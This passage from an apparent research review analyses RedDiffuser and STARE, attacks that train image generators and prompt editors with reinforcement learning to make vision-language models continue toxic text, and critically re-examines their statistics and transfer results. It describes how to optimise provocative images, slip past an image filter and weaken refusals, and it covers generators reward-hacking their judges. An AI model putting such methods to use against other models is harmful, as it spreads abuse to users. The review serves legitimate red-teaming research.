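The baseline is added for illustration and is not part of the DDPO formula above. Without it, the contributions would be 0.6 and −0.2, which also average 0.2. But if only one sample were available, +1 would give a gradient of 0.6, three times the average, and −1 would move the mean in the wrong direction. With the baseline, either sample gives 0.2. In general, subtracting a constant does not change the expected gradient, because the average of ∇log p is zero, and a well-chosen constant makes the estimate less noisy.

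#### Comparing pictures for the same prefix

Black and colleagues normalize the rewards separately for each image prompt by subtracting that prompt's running average, which acts like a baseline, and dividing by the standard deviation.

Comparing pictures for the same prefix is particularly useful for toxic continuation, because the prefix also affects the score. An openly abusive prefix might score 0.7 with any picture, while a milder one scores 0.1 with a dull picture and 0.3 with an effective one. If raw rewards are used, every picture for the abusive prefix looks better than the best picture for the mild one. Subtracting each prefix's average reward leaves differences due to the pictures and some chance.

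Flow-GRPO, a newer algorithm, compares pictures generated from the same prompt. According to the *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026), it subtracts the group's average reward from each picture's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.6 and 0.2 would become +1 and −1. Flow-GRPO also extends reinforcement learning to flow-matching models, a newer kind of image generator. These models normally follow a fixed path from the starting noise to the picture, so the algorithm adds randomness to the steps to create alternatives that it can make more or less probable. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) mentions GRPO-Guard, a further development that limits the damage from pursuing a reward too far. RedDiffuser uses the older DDPO algorithm and an older generator, so its results may understate what the same attack could achieve with current tools.

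### Using each picture more than once

Rewards are expensive, because each one requires a new picture and fresh output from the target model. One version of DDPO, which RedDiffuser also uses, saves effort by making several updates from the same batch of pictures. After the first update, however, the pictures come from an outdated version of the generator. The formula corrects for this with a probability ratio:

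∇J = average of r(x_0, c) × Σ_t [p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_old(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)] × ∇log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

Here p_old is the probability under the version of the generator that made the pictures, and the average is over those pictures. If the updated generator is 1.2 times as likely to take a step, that step counts 1.2 times as much. Before the first update, every ratio is 1, so the formula matches the earlier one.

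The correction is only approximate, because it treats each step separately. An exact correction for the whole path would multiply the ratios of all the steps, so even small changes would compound. A ratio of 1.02 at each of 50 steps, for example, gives a product of about 2.7. Black and colleagues therefore limit the updates by clipping, as in PPO. Once a step's ratio moves outside a narrow band around 1 in the direction the reward favors, that step no longer contributes to the update. They needed a much narrower band than is usual in reinforcement learning.

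### The toxicity reward and the match reward

RedDiffuser's reward has two parts:

total reward = toxicity reward + λ × match reward

The toxicity reward is the average of Detoxify's six scores for the target model's continuation. The match reward measures how well the picture fits its image prompt, and λ is the weight on this reward. Wang and Ma tested λ at 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

Wang and colleagues calculate the match reward by asking the target model for a short description of the picture and comparing the description with the image prompt. Each picture takes two queries, one for the continuation and one for the description. The idea comes from Black and colleagues, who used LLaVA's descriptions to train a generator to draw unusual scenes, such as a dolphin riding a bike.

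The match reward uses BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) to measure how similar the image prompt and the description are in meaning. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in the sentence. For each word of the prompt, the program finds the most similar word in the description, and the reward is the average of these similarities.

For example, the image prompt "dark school hallway" might be compared with the description "an empty corridor in a school". If the similarities were 0.55 for "dark" and "empty", 0.95 for "school" in both texts, and 0.90 for "hallway" and "corridor", the match reward would be 0.80. An exact word comparison would match only "school".

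Suppose the continuation written for this picture has Detoxify scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0, 0 and 0. The toxicity reward is 1.8 / 6 = 0.30. With λ = 0.1, the match reward adds 0.08, for a total of 0.38.

### What the match reward prevents

A generator trained to maximize a single score can stop producing recognizable pictures. When Black and colleagues rewarded large files, which are hard to compress, their generator eventually produced only noise. A generator rewarded only for toxicity could similarly start producing noise, or pictures unrelated to their image prompts.

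The match reward also discourages mode collapse, because one shocking picture cannot match many different image prompts, even if it provokes toxic text with every prefix. It does less to prevent collapse within a single image prompt, where the generator could draw nearly the same picture each time and still match the description.

In this role, the match reward resembles the KL penalty for attackers that write text, but it is looser because it checks only whether the prompt's content is still there. The generator can therefore change the style and mood of its pictures. It can also add details, because the score is based on finding each word of the image prompt in the description, with no penalty for extra words. For example, a picture of a hallway with garbage and ominous shadows, like one that Wang and Ma show, can still match a prompt for a hallway.

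The constraint is probably mild with the weights Wang and Ma chose. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues found that BERTScore values occupy only part of their theoretical range, so a value of 0.8 is hard to interpret on its own and the differences between values matter more. Suppose an unrelated picture has a match reward of 0.7 and a faithful one 0.9. At λ = 0.1, this difference adds 0.02 to the total reward. An increase of just over 0.12 on one of the six toxicity labels would outweigh it, and the generator would then get a higher reward by ignoring the image prompt.

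The target model's descriptions can also be wrong. Black and colleagues trained a generator on prompts for a certain number of animals, with LLaVA again describing the pictures. The generator learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture showed eight turtles under the garbled words "sixx ttutttas", and LLaVA took the written number as the count. RedDiffuser's reward has no term that would rule out such writing, although Wang and colleagues list as an advantage that their method does not rely on text in pictures, which a text-recognition program could detect.

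Wang and Ma also stop training early to limit reward hacking, in which a learner raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. They use a separate measure, CLIPScore, to check how well the pictures match the image prompts. This check is only partly independent, because CLIPScore and LLaVA use the same family of image encoder, CLIP.

### A higher reward does not always mean a higher toxicity rate

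RedDiffuser trains its generator on the average of six scores, but the toxicity rate depends on whether any one of them exceeds 0.5. The two measures can rank outputs in opposite ways:

| Detoxify scores | Counts as toxic? | Toxicity reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 on one label, 0 on the other five | Yes | 0.085 |
| 0.45 on all six labels | No | 0.45 |

The output that counts as harmless earns more than five times the reward of the one that counts as toxic. If training replaced outputs like the one in the first row with outputs like the one in the second, the reward would rise and the toxicity rate would fall.

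Real scores are rarely this extreme because the labels overlap. A severe insult usually also scores high for general toxicity. But in Wang and Ma's main test on LLaVA, the share of outputs above 0.5 on Detoxify's general toxicity label equaled the share above 0.5 on any label for every method, so that label alone determined the toxicity rate. It makes up only one sixth of the toxicity reward. The generator can earn the rest by making an output that already counts as toxic more obscene or insulting, which leaves the toxicity rate unchanged.

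The average is probably also higher for some kinds of offense than for others. Hanu warns in *toxic bert* that Detoxify is likely to classify a comment with swear words as toxic, regardless of the writer's tone or intent. A crude insult can score high on the toxic, obscene and insult labels. A politely worded threat may score high on only one or two, so its average is lower even if a reader would find it more alarming.

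A reward equal to the highest of the six scores would track the toxicity rate more closely, since the highest score exceeds 0.5 exactly when the output counts as toxic. However, it would give no credit for offenses on additional labels, while the average does, which is useful to a red team that cares about severity. Both rewards give the generator more information than a yes-or-no reward at the threshold would. For example, a picture that raises every score from 0.1 to 0.4 earns a higher reward under both, although the output still doesn't count as toxic.

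One of Wang and Ma's results fits this mismatch. Training on the toxicity reward alone (λ = 0) produced more obscene and more insulting outputs than the greedy search, but a slightly lower toxicity rate on the same prefixes. The rates differ by only about three outputs, so the difference could also be due to chance.

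## What the RedDiffuser experiments show

*Reinforced Diffuser for Red Teaming Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the RedDiffuser paper, reported that the method raised LLaVA's toxicity rate by 10.69 percentage points on the training prefixes and by 8.91 points on new ones. Wang and Ma's final version has the same figures. Both figures are differences between using pictures from the trained generator and using no picture, so they combine the effects of adding an image, searching for a good image prompt and training the generator. On the new prefixes, the training accounts for only 1.88 of the 8.91 points, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

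### How the tests worked

The target model was LLaVA-1.5-7B. Wang and colleagues trained their generators on the first 132 of the 1,199 challenging prefixes and report their main results on the same 132. They held out the other 1,067 to test whether the attack works on unseen prefixes. They kept the training set small because adding prefixes slowed training and barely improved results on unseen ones.

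The generator was not trained on the held-out prefixes, but the attack's prompt search apparently still runs on them. That search tries several pictures with each prefix, so the prefixes are not new to the attack as a whole.

The experiments compare four ways of presenting a prefix:

- Text only: LLaVA receives the prefix without a picture.
- One image prompt: Gemini writes a single image prompt for the prefix, and the ordinary Stable Diffusion generator draws it.
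- Searched prompt: the greedy search chooses the image prompt, and the ordinary generator draws it.
- Trained generator: a generator that has been through reinforcement learning draws the picture.

Wang and colleagues trained four generators, each with a different weight λ on the match reward. They tested the generators using Perspective API as well as Detoxify. Because Perspective API was not used in training, they could check that the generators had not just learned to exploit Detoxify's mistakes.

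### The toxicity rates

These are the toxicity rates for LLaVA, in percent:

| Condition | Main set, Detoxify | Main set, Perspective API | Held-out set, Detoxify | Held-out set, Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 58.01 | 53.03 | 70.54 | 70.00 |
| One image prompt | 55.72 | 55.30 | 76.64 | 75.63 |
| Searched prompt | 64.12 | 58.33 | 77.57 | 77.60 |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 61.83 | 58.33 | 79.45 | 79.28 |
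| Trained, λ = 0.05 | 62.59 | 58.33 | 78.33 | 77.50 |
| Trained, λ = 0.1 | 68.70 | 61.36 | 78.70 | 78.16 |
| Trained, λ = 0.2 | 63.35 | 62.12 | 79.36 | 78.81 |

Even with no picture (top row), LLaVA's output was toxic for more than half of the prefixes, although some of these outputs may count as toxic only because they repeat the prefix. This result surprised Wang and colleagues, who treat it as a weakness in its own right. A developer who wanted to fix toxic continuation in LLaVA would have to start with how the model responds to text alone.

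Most of the toxic outputs were crude. On the held-out set, Detoxify classified 60.31% of the text-only outputs as obscene and 35.27% as insults, and the trained generators raised these shares to up to 67.44% and 42.02%. Threats and attacks on a person's identity were much rarer. Threats made up 2.53% of outputs with text only, 4.12% with one ordinary image prompt, and at most 4.69% with a trained generator, so most of the rise occurred without any training.

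### Where the gains come from

Because each condition adds one ingredient to the previous one, subtracting neighboring rows splits the total gain into steps. The percentages also reveal how many outputs Detoxify scored. All the main-set figures match whole numbers out of 131 (90 of 131 is 68.70%, for example), and the held-out figures match whole numbers out of 1,066. Each total is one short of the number of prefixes, so each condition seems to rest on a single continuation per prefix. The table uses the best of the four trained generators on each set, as Wang and colleagues do for their overall gains:

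| Step | Main set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an image | −2.29 points (−3 sentences) | +6.10 points (+65 sentences) |
| Searching for a better image prompt | +8.40 points (+11 sentences) | +0.93 points (+10 sentences) |
| Training the generator | +4.58 points (+6 sentences) | +1.88 points (+20 sentences) |
| Total | +10.69 points (+14 sentences) | +8.91 points (+95 sentences) |

On the held-out set, about two thirds of the gain comes from giving LLaVA any picture of the subject, and about a fifth comes from reinforcement learning. The split is similar on Perspective API's scores, where adding an image contributes 5.63 points, the search 1.97 and reinforcement learning 1.68.

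On the main set, by contrast, an ordinary image slightly lowers the toxicity rate, and the search accounts for most of the attack's effect. Wang and colleagues consider this set the more demanding test because LLaVA's continuations of its prefixes were less toxic to begin with. (They chose the prefixes by position in the list and noticed this only afterward.) Although a lower starting point leaves more room for an attack to show an effect, the held-out set is the better guide to what the attack would do elsewhere, because it has eight times as many sentences and the generators did not train on them.

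### How much could be chance

A standard error estimates how far a result would typically move if the researchers repeated the test with a fresh sample. For a toxicity rate p from n independent outputs, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For the main set, the standard error is 4.3 points for text only and 4.1 points for the best trained generator. The standard error of the difference between them is √(4.3² + 4.1²), or about 5.9 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 10.69-point gain extends about two standard errors on either side, from about −1 to 22, so it just includes zero.

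The held-out set gives more precise estimates. The total gain of 8.91 points and the 6.10 points from adding an image each have a standard error of about 1.9, so neither is likely to be due to chance. The 1.88 points from reinforcement learning have a standard error of about 1.8, so a gain of that size would often appear even if the training had no effect.

#### The same prefixes in every condition

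These estimates treat the outputs in each condition as independent samples, but Wang and colleagues used the same prefixes throughout. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) illustrates why this matters with exam scores, where a ten-point lead is stronger evidence if both candidates sat the same exam than if they sat different ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two systems question by question. Some prefixes lead to a toxic continuation whatever the picture, while others almost never do. A paired comparison removes this variation, so its standard error is usually smaller.

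The paired error depends on which sentences changed from harmless to toxic or back, but the published tables give only totals. As a rough rule, the paired error in sentences is about the square root of the number that changed in either direction. The best trained generator had a net gain of 20 toxic sentences on the held-out set. If 60 sentences had become toxic and 40 had stopped being toxic, the standard error would be 10 sentences and the gain, at twice that, would be borderline. If 110 had become toxic and 90 had stopped, the standard error would be about 14 and the gain would be unremarkable.

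So the training effect would be statistically clear only if fewer than about one in ten sentences switched between toxic and non-toxic continuations. That seems optimistic, since every picture was new and language models' output is usually partly random. The main-set total is more likely to pass, because its gain of 14 sentences would be clear if no more than about 50 of the 131 had switched.

#### The best of four

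Choosing the highest of several noisy results also tends to overstate the gains. Wang and colleagues trained four generators, and their overall figures use whichever did best in each test: λ = 0.1 for the main set and for Gemini, λ = 0 for the held-out set, and λ = 0.05 for Llama.

Suppose that the training did nothing and that every trained generator had a true rate of 64.12% on the main set, the same as the searched prompts with the ordinary generator. If the four results were independent samples of 131 sentences, the best of them would still come out at about 68.4% on average. The actual best was 68.70%. (The shared prefixes make the four results more alike than independent samples would be, so the true effect of selection is probably somewhat smaller.)

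Averaging the four generators avoids the problem. On the main set, Detoxify flagged 81, 82, 90 and 83 of their outputs as toxic. The average is 84, the same as for the searched prompts alone, and three of the four generators scored below that. Detoxify's scores on this set therefore provide no evidence that reinforcement learning helped. Perspective API's scores are slightly more favorable, with two generators tying with the searched prompts and the other two gaining four and five sentences.

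The held-out results are more encouraging. All four generators beat the searched prompts on Detoxify's scores, by 1.4 points on average. Three of the four beat them on Perspective API's scores, where the average gain across all four was 0.8 points. This is some evidence for a small real effect, but it is weaker than four independent successes would be, because all four comparisons share one baseline. If the searched prompts happened to do badly in that run, every trained generator would look better than it is.

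Choosing λ on the main set and keeping it for the held-out set would be fairer. That gives λ = 0.1 and a held-out gain of 1.13 points over the searched prompts, instead of 1.88.

Wang and colleagues argue that the effect is not an artifact of Detoxify because the two classifiers agree. This is reasonable for the total gain, but both classifiers scored the same continuations, so their agreement does not rule out chance effects from the choice of pictures or words.

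#### What a clearer test would need

A test that treats the conditions as independent would need about 7,500 prefixes per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.88 points. A paired test would need fewer. Sampling several pictures and continuations for each prefix would also help, up to a point. In an example by Miller, in which questions vary evenly from very hard to very easy, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More answers could never cut it by more than two thirds, because the choice of questions still adds variation. The effect of training also varies by chance from one training run to another, so a thorough test would train several generators with the same λ.

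The size of the effect matters because the training takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues used eight data-center GPUs and list the computing requirements among the method's limitations, whereas prompt search only needs to query existing models. On this evidence, a red team seeking toxic continuations from LLaVA would get most of them by pairing each prefix with an ordinary generated picture.

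### What the match reward changed

λ had a clearer effect on the pictures than on the toxicity rate. On CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture fits its image prompt, the ordinary generator scored 44.47. The generator trained without the match reward scored 41.87, and the scores then rose steadily with λ, through 42.86 and 44.02 to 44.80. The match reward therefore did what its designers intended.

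Even without it, the score fell by only about 6%. When training stopped, the generator was still producing recognizable pictures related to the prompts. The toxicity rates show no matching trend. On the held-out set, the highest rates came from the two extremes, λ = 0 and λ = 0.2. In these tests, keeping the pictures faithful to the prompts caused little or no detectable drop in toxicity.

Wang and colleagues also compare a few pictures. From the same prompt, the ordinary generator draws a fairly neutral picture of an overweight person eating a sandwich, while the trained ones draw a caricature. A prompt for a picture of a woman produces more sexually suggestive images after training. These examples suggest that training changed the tone of the pictures in the intended direction. Because the researchers selected these pictures, the examples do not show how common such changes were or how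 much they affected LLaVA's text.

### Transfer to Gemini and Llama

Wang and colleagues then gave pictures from the four generators, all trained only against LLaVA, to Gemini-1.5-flash and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. Both models date from before 2025. The percentages imply nearly 1,200 scored outputs per condition, so the tests seem to have used the whole challenging subset. Detoxify gave these toxicity rates, in percent:

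| Target model | Text only | λ = 0 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 76.23 | 80.30 | 79.14 | 81.33 | 81.00 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 15.02 | 41.01 | 41.85 | 41.81 | 41.15 |

The best generator raised Gemini's rate of toxic continuations by 5.10 points and Llama's by 26.83. The gains were similar when measured with Perspective API, at 4.26 and 26.56 points. Llama's gain is far too large to be chance, since its standard error is about 1.8 points.

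Wang and colleagues conclude that their attack transfers across models and gets past even Llama's stronger safeguards. Their comparison doesn't show that the training is responsible, because neither test includes ordinary pictures from the untrained generator. The training would have added about 4 points if those pictures had raised Llama's rate to 38%, but almost 27 if they had left it at 15%, and the published figures fit both cases. Mao and colleagues did include ordinary generated pictures in their transfer tests for STARE.

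RedDiffuser's pictures raised Gemini's toxicity rate by 5.10 points, but the effect of adding an ordinary picture could easily explain the whole increase. On LLaVA's held-out set, adding an ordinary picture raised the rate by 6.10 points.

Llama's gain is much larger, but it too could come mostly from having a picture in the input. Wang and colleagues attribute Llama's low text-only rate to frequent refusals, so anything that made Llama refuse less often would raise its toxicity rate. The results for the four generators were also all within 0.84 points of one another. That would be expected if the presence of a picture caused most of the gain, although four similarly trained generators might have similar effects for other reasons.

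#### What a blank picture can do

Even a blank image can change how often a VLM refuses. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and to 655 harmful ones. They tested 22 settings, each a model with its reasoning mode fixed on or off. The white image clearly changed the readiness to refuse in 17 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. In most settings, everyday photographs had about the same effect as the white image, while neutral text of the same length usually did not.

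Some of these changes were as large as Llama's. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that came with VLGuard, a safety-training dataset. The blank white image cut refusals of harmful requests from 61.8% to 29.3% in the first version and raised them from 87.2% to 95.4% in the second. When the researchers stopped the first version from using the image in its later processing, refusals recovered to 55.0%, so most of the drop depended on the model using the image.

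*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller changes. Five of its ten models refused more than 90% of direct harmful requests with a harmful picture, a blank one or none. The largest drop from a blank picture was 7.4 points. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text, but Zhang and colleagues say their own results contradict this.

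Much of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of requests. Both teams tested Qwen3-VL-8B, and both found that a blank image raised its refusals of harmful requests from about 97% to 98.5%. The model already refused nearly all of these requests, so the rate had little room to rise. On harmless requests that only sounded risky, Zhang and colleagues found that refusals rose from 50.3% to 77.6%. An unfinished insult is also less clear-cut than a direct request for something harmful, so refusals to continue one may be easier to shift.

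*MultiTrust* (2024), a benchmark for multimodal models, offers more direct evidence because it used the continuation task itself, with 80 prefixes from RealToxicityPrompts. GPT-4-Vision refused 26.2% of the prefixes when given text alone. When unrelated pictures were attached, GPT-4-Vision and Claude 3 each refused more than 90%, and their outputs became much less toxic. Two other commercial models changed in the opposite direction.

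The effect of an ordinary picture therefore has to be measured separately for each model. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, so their results show only that a picture by itself could have caused Llama's gain. A researcher could test this by giving Llama images that the untrained generator draws from the same prompts.

Whatever the cause, the transfer test still matters to developers. Llama's toxicity rate was 15% with text only and above 40% with these pictures, so anyone who had tested it without pictures would have greatly underestimated how often it continues hostile text.

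### The image-filter test

Wang and Ma also tested the attack with a filter that blocks some images. The toxicity rate over all inputs rose from 37.45% to 69.39%, the largest gain in any of the tests, and the share of images that passed the filter rose from 49.96% to 94.50%.

Dividing the first pair of figures by the second gives the toxicity rate among images that passed the filter, which was about 75% before and 73% after. Images that passed were no more likely to provoke toxic text than before, so the whole gain came from more images passing.

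## Training the prompt editor and the image generator together

RedDiffuser finalizes its image prompts before it trains the generator, whereas STARE, by Mao and colleagues, trains a prompt editor and an image generator together. The editor rewrites the prompt, the generator draws a picture from it, and both learn from the toxicity of the target model's continuation. Mao and colleagues also tried to find out when during denoising a picture acquires its effect.

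### How the two levels work

The editor converts the prefix into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prefix's meaning. A neural network changes those numbers, and a program called vec2text turns them back into a sentence, which serves as the image prompt.

For each prefix, the editor produces four versions of the text, and the generator makes eight pictures from each. The target model receives all 32 pictures, each with a text to continue, and Detoxify scores the continuations. As in RedDiffuser, the generator's reward is the toxicity score plus a weighted match reward. Here the match reward is CLIPScore, which compares the picture with the prompt directly, so each picture takes one query to the target model instead of two.

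The editor's reward for a version is the average reward of its eight pictures, plus a bonus for staying close to the original meaning and another for converting cleanly back into words. Averaging over eight pictures gives the editor much steadier feedback than the single picture in each round of RedDiffuser's greedy search. The closeness bonus is only a loose constraint because it is small. An edit that leaves the meaning unchanged gets a bonus of 0.3, which shrinks to zero once the similarity falls to 0.7. An edit that adds more than 0.3 to the average reward therefore more than makes up for losing the whole bonus, although a separate limit caps the size of any edit.

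The generator is Stable Diffusion 3.5-Medium, a flow-matching model. Mao and colleagues freeze its weights and train a small add-on, a technique known as low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They add Gaussian noise to each step, as in *Flow-GRPO* (2025). A KL penalty keeps the retrained generator near the original one. Because both generators use the same amount of noise, σ, the penalty at each step has a simple form:

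KL = |μ_new − μ_original|² / (2σ²)

The two μ's are the average next pictures that the retrained and original generators would produce from the same noisy picture. Doubling the distance between them quadruples the penalty.

### Group relative policy optimization

Both parts of STARE learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind Flow-GRPO. It comes from DeepSeekMath, a project to improve mathematical reasoning in language models, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. PPO usually trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, then compares each actual reward with the prediction. GRPO needs no second network, because it scores each attempt against others at the same task:

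advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four pictures for one prefix earn rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Their average is 0.3 and their standard deviation is about 0.187, so the advantages are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The update makes the denoising steps that led to the fourth picture more probable and those that led to the first two less probable. The third picture, which is exactly average, has no effect. (The example divides the squared deviations by four, the convention in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by three would give −0.93, −0.46, 0 and 1.39.)

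Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how much the rewards differed. Rewards of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 produce the same four advantages as rewards ten times as large, so a prefix for which no picture works can affect the generator's training as much as one for which some pictures work very well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same bias in language models, where questions that a model almost always answers correctly or almost always answers wrongly get extra weight. In STARE, if none of the pictures provokes toxic text, small differences in the match reward determine which ones count as successes.

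The editor is trained by comparing the average rewards of its four versions of the text, while the generator is trained by comparing all 32 pictures, including those made from different versions. Suppose the pictures for one version average 0.5, those for another average 0.1, and the average over all 32 is 0.3. A picture from the first version with a reward of 0.4 gets a positive advantage even though it is below average for its version, and a picture from the second with a reward of 0.2 gets a negative advantage even though it is above average for its version. The generator's advantages therefore depend partly on which version of the text each picture came from, which makes its training noisier than comparing pictures within each version would.

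The training gives every denoising step that led to a picture the same advantage rather than rewarding each step separately, despite the "step-wise" in the paper's title. It therefore does not itself distinguish early steps from late ones.

### The attacks used for comparison

Mao and colleagues compare STARE with three attacks that search for prompts and leave the image generator unchanged. All three were designed to make an image generator produce unsafe pictures, so the researchers had to adapt them to toxic continuation.

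PGJ, from *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models* (2024), uses a language model to replace unsafe words with harmless phrases for things that look similar, such as "watermelon juice" for "blood". *DiffZOO* (2024) replaces words with likely alternatives. It chooses the replacements by varying its settings slightly in both directions and measuring how a score changes, so it needs no gradients from the generator. *ART* (2024) searches for prompts that seem safe but lead to harmful pictures. In each of the adapted version's five rounds, a guide model inspects the picture and suggests a change, and a second model rewrites the prompt.

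These methods are weak baselines for this task. PGJ's substitutions help a prompt get past a filter that looks for unsafe words, but an attacker who runs an open image generator does not face such a filter. PGJ also makes its changes in one pass, with no feedback from the target model. ART's guide model receives the images but not the toxicity of the continuations, which is the signal STARE learns from. Results for such attacks also depend heavily on the generator. *RISE* (2026) rebuilt PGJ with a different language model, and this version succeeded in 96% of attempts on SDXL, an open generator, and in none on the commercial DALL·E 3.

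The fourth comparison is much closer because it trains the same image generator with DDPO, the algorithm RedDiffuser uses, and has the same access to the generator and the target model. Mao and colleagues call it "flat" reinforcement learning, which implies that it has no prompt editor.

### Results on LLaVA

The attackers trained on 10,000 prefixes from RealToxicityPrompts. The target model was LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, a newer version than the one in RedDiffuser's tests. These are its toxicity rates on 1,000 held-out prefixes from the same dataset and 1,000 from PolygloToxicityPrompts, in percent by Detoxify's scores:

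| Attack | RealToxicityPrompts | PolygloToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 5.20 | 6.90 |
| Ordinary generated picture | 11.15 | 17.30 |
| PGJ | 14.86 | 19.66 |
| DiffZOO | 17.20 | 21.70 |
| ART | 18.62 | 22.01 |
| DDPO, generator only | 27.84 | 27.92 |
| STARE, match weight 0.2 | 31.36 | 30.16 |

The text-only rates are far below those of RedDiffuser, which took all its prefixes from the hardest part of the dataset. The mix of labels also differs. In RedDiffuser's main test, every toxic output was flagged under the general toxicity label. Under STARE on RealToxicityPrompts, only 17.10% of outputs exceeded 0.5 on that label, while 29.73% counted as obscene.

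The abstract reports a 68% improvement in attack success over "state-of-the-art black-box and white-box baselines". That figure is the relative gain over ART alone, which treats the image generator as a black box (31.36% against 18.62%). The gain over DDPO, the white-box baseline, is 3.52 percentage points, or 13% in relative terms. The gain over ART also depends on the classifier. Perspective API, which supplied no rewards in training, gives 17.95% for ART and 24.64% for STARE, a relative gain of 37%. The Perspective API results do not include DDPO, so the closer and more informative comparison relies on Detoxify alone.

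#### How solid the gain over DDPO is

The published standard errors are 0.66 points for STARE and 0.63 for DDPO, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points. STARE's 3.52-point lead is therefore unlikely to be chance. However, its 31.36% comes from the best of three match weights. The other two produced 28.93% and 28.54%, only 1.09 and 0.70 points above DDPO. The average gain over the three weights is 1.8 points on both RealToxicityPrompts and PolygloToxicityPrompts. STARE beat DDPO in all six comparisons, so a real advantage is likely, but it is probably closer to two points than to four.

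Mao and colleagues argue that the comparison with DDPO separates the benefit of the two-level design from the benefit of more computation. But they report that STARE took 288 GPU-hours to train and DDPO took 216, which weakens this argument. The comparison also changes two things, since STARE adds an editor and replaces DDPO with GRPO.

### What each part contributes

Each part of STARE works without the other. On RealToxicityPrompts, the prompt editor with an ordinary generator reached a toxicity rate of 22.04%, and the trained generator without the editor reached 25.56%. These are gains of 10.89 and 14.41 percentage points over ordinary pictures. The full system gained 20.21 points, less than the 25.30-point sum of the separate gains. The two parts' effects on toxicity rates therefore partly overlap, although the paper describes the parts as working in synergy.

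DDPO's 27.84% is also higher than the 25.56% that GRPO reached without the editor, so the switch to GRPO does not explain STARE's lead. The editor added 5.80 points to the GRPO-trained generator. It might have added a similar amount to the DDPO-trained one, which would have put DDPO ahead, but the tests did not include that combination.

Removing the match reward lowered the toxicity rate to 26.43%, and its highest weight gave the highest rate, even though the match reward competes with the toxicity reward. Perhaps pictures that still show their subject clearly give the target model more to write about. But Perspective API's scores barely changed, from 24.58% without the match reward to 24.64% at its highest weight. The match reward therefore seems to reduce toxicity little, if at all, as in RedDiffuser's tests.

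### Which text the target model received

If an attack is meant to elicit toxic text through images, it should leave the prompt unchanged, or its evaluation should at least measure the prompt's effect separately. STARE's editor changes the prompt, and the target model probably received the edited version. Mao and colleagues write that the VLM extends "the prompt given both the prompt and generated image", and that the transfer tests used "generated pairs of prompt and image". Their published examples also pair each continuation with an edited prompt.

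In these examples, the editor makes the text nastier by inserting insulting words for the people described and, in one case, presenting an injury as deserved. Jain and colleagues found correlations between the toxicity of prompts and continuations, which suggests that such a prefix would raise the toxicity rate even without a picture. The experiments did not include a test of the edited text alone, so the 10.89 points that the editor gained with an ordinary generator could come from the text, the pictures or both. The same is true of the 5.80 points it added to the trained generator.

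Training the generator without the editor avoids this problem because the text stays the same. It raised the toxicity rate from 11.15% with ordinary pictures to 25.56%, and from 17.30% to 24.58% on PolygloToxicityPrompts. The gains measured with Perspective API were similar, at 11.92 and 8.55 points. This is the best evidence in either study that reinforcement learning can make an image generator's pictures more provocative.

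It also contrasts with RedDiffuser, whose training added only 1.88 points on held-out prefixes. Mao and colleagues used a newer generator, trained on 10,000 prefixes where Wang and colleagues used 132, and chose milder prefixes, which left far more outputs that a picture could turn toxic. Any of these differences could matter, but no experiment has varied them one at a time. The algorithm is unlikely to be the cause, because DDPO gained 16.69 points over ordinary pictures in the newer tests.

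STARE's toxicity rate also depends on how the instruction is worded. Mao and colleagues tried four ways of asking LLaVA to continue the text, and the rate ranged from 29.53% when the instruction asked for a professional tone to 33.12% when it cast the model as a creative writer. This 3.59-point difference is about as large as STARE's gain over DDPO.

### Transfer to other models

Unlike RedDiffuser's transfer tests, those of Mao and colleagues include ordinary pictures for comparison. The researchers took the attacks they had trained against LLaVA and gave them to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, and to two commercial models, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, all of which have since been overtaken by newer ones. These are the toxicity rates on RealToxicityPrompts, in percent:

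| Target model | Text only | Ordinary picture | DDPO | STARE, match weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.50 | 7.29 | 17.65 | 21.47 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 2.20 | 5.63 | 14.12 | 15.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.80 | 4.82 | 12.08 | 13.64 |

An ordinary picture at least doubled the toxicity rate in each model, but it accounts for only a fifth to a quarter of the total rise under STARE. The optimized attack produced the rest, though some of that may again be due to edited text, so the DDPO column is a better measure of the pictures' effect. If DDPO left the text unchanged, its pictures raised the toxicity rate over ordinary ones by 10.36 points in Qwen2.5-VL, 8.49 in Gemini-2.5-Pro and 7.26 in GPT-5.4. An attacker can therefore train on a freely available model and still affect commercial models whose outputs weren't used in the training.

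STARE's lead over DDPO shrinks on the commercial models, to 1.70 points on Gemini-2.5-Pro and 1.56 on GPT-5.4. Each gap is a little over twice its standard error.

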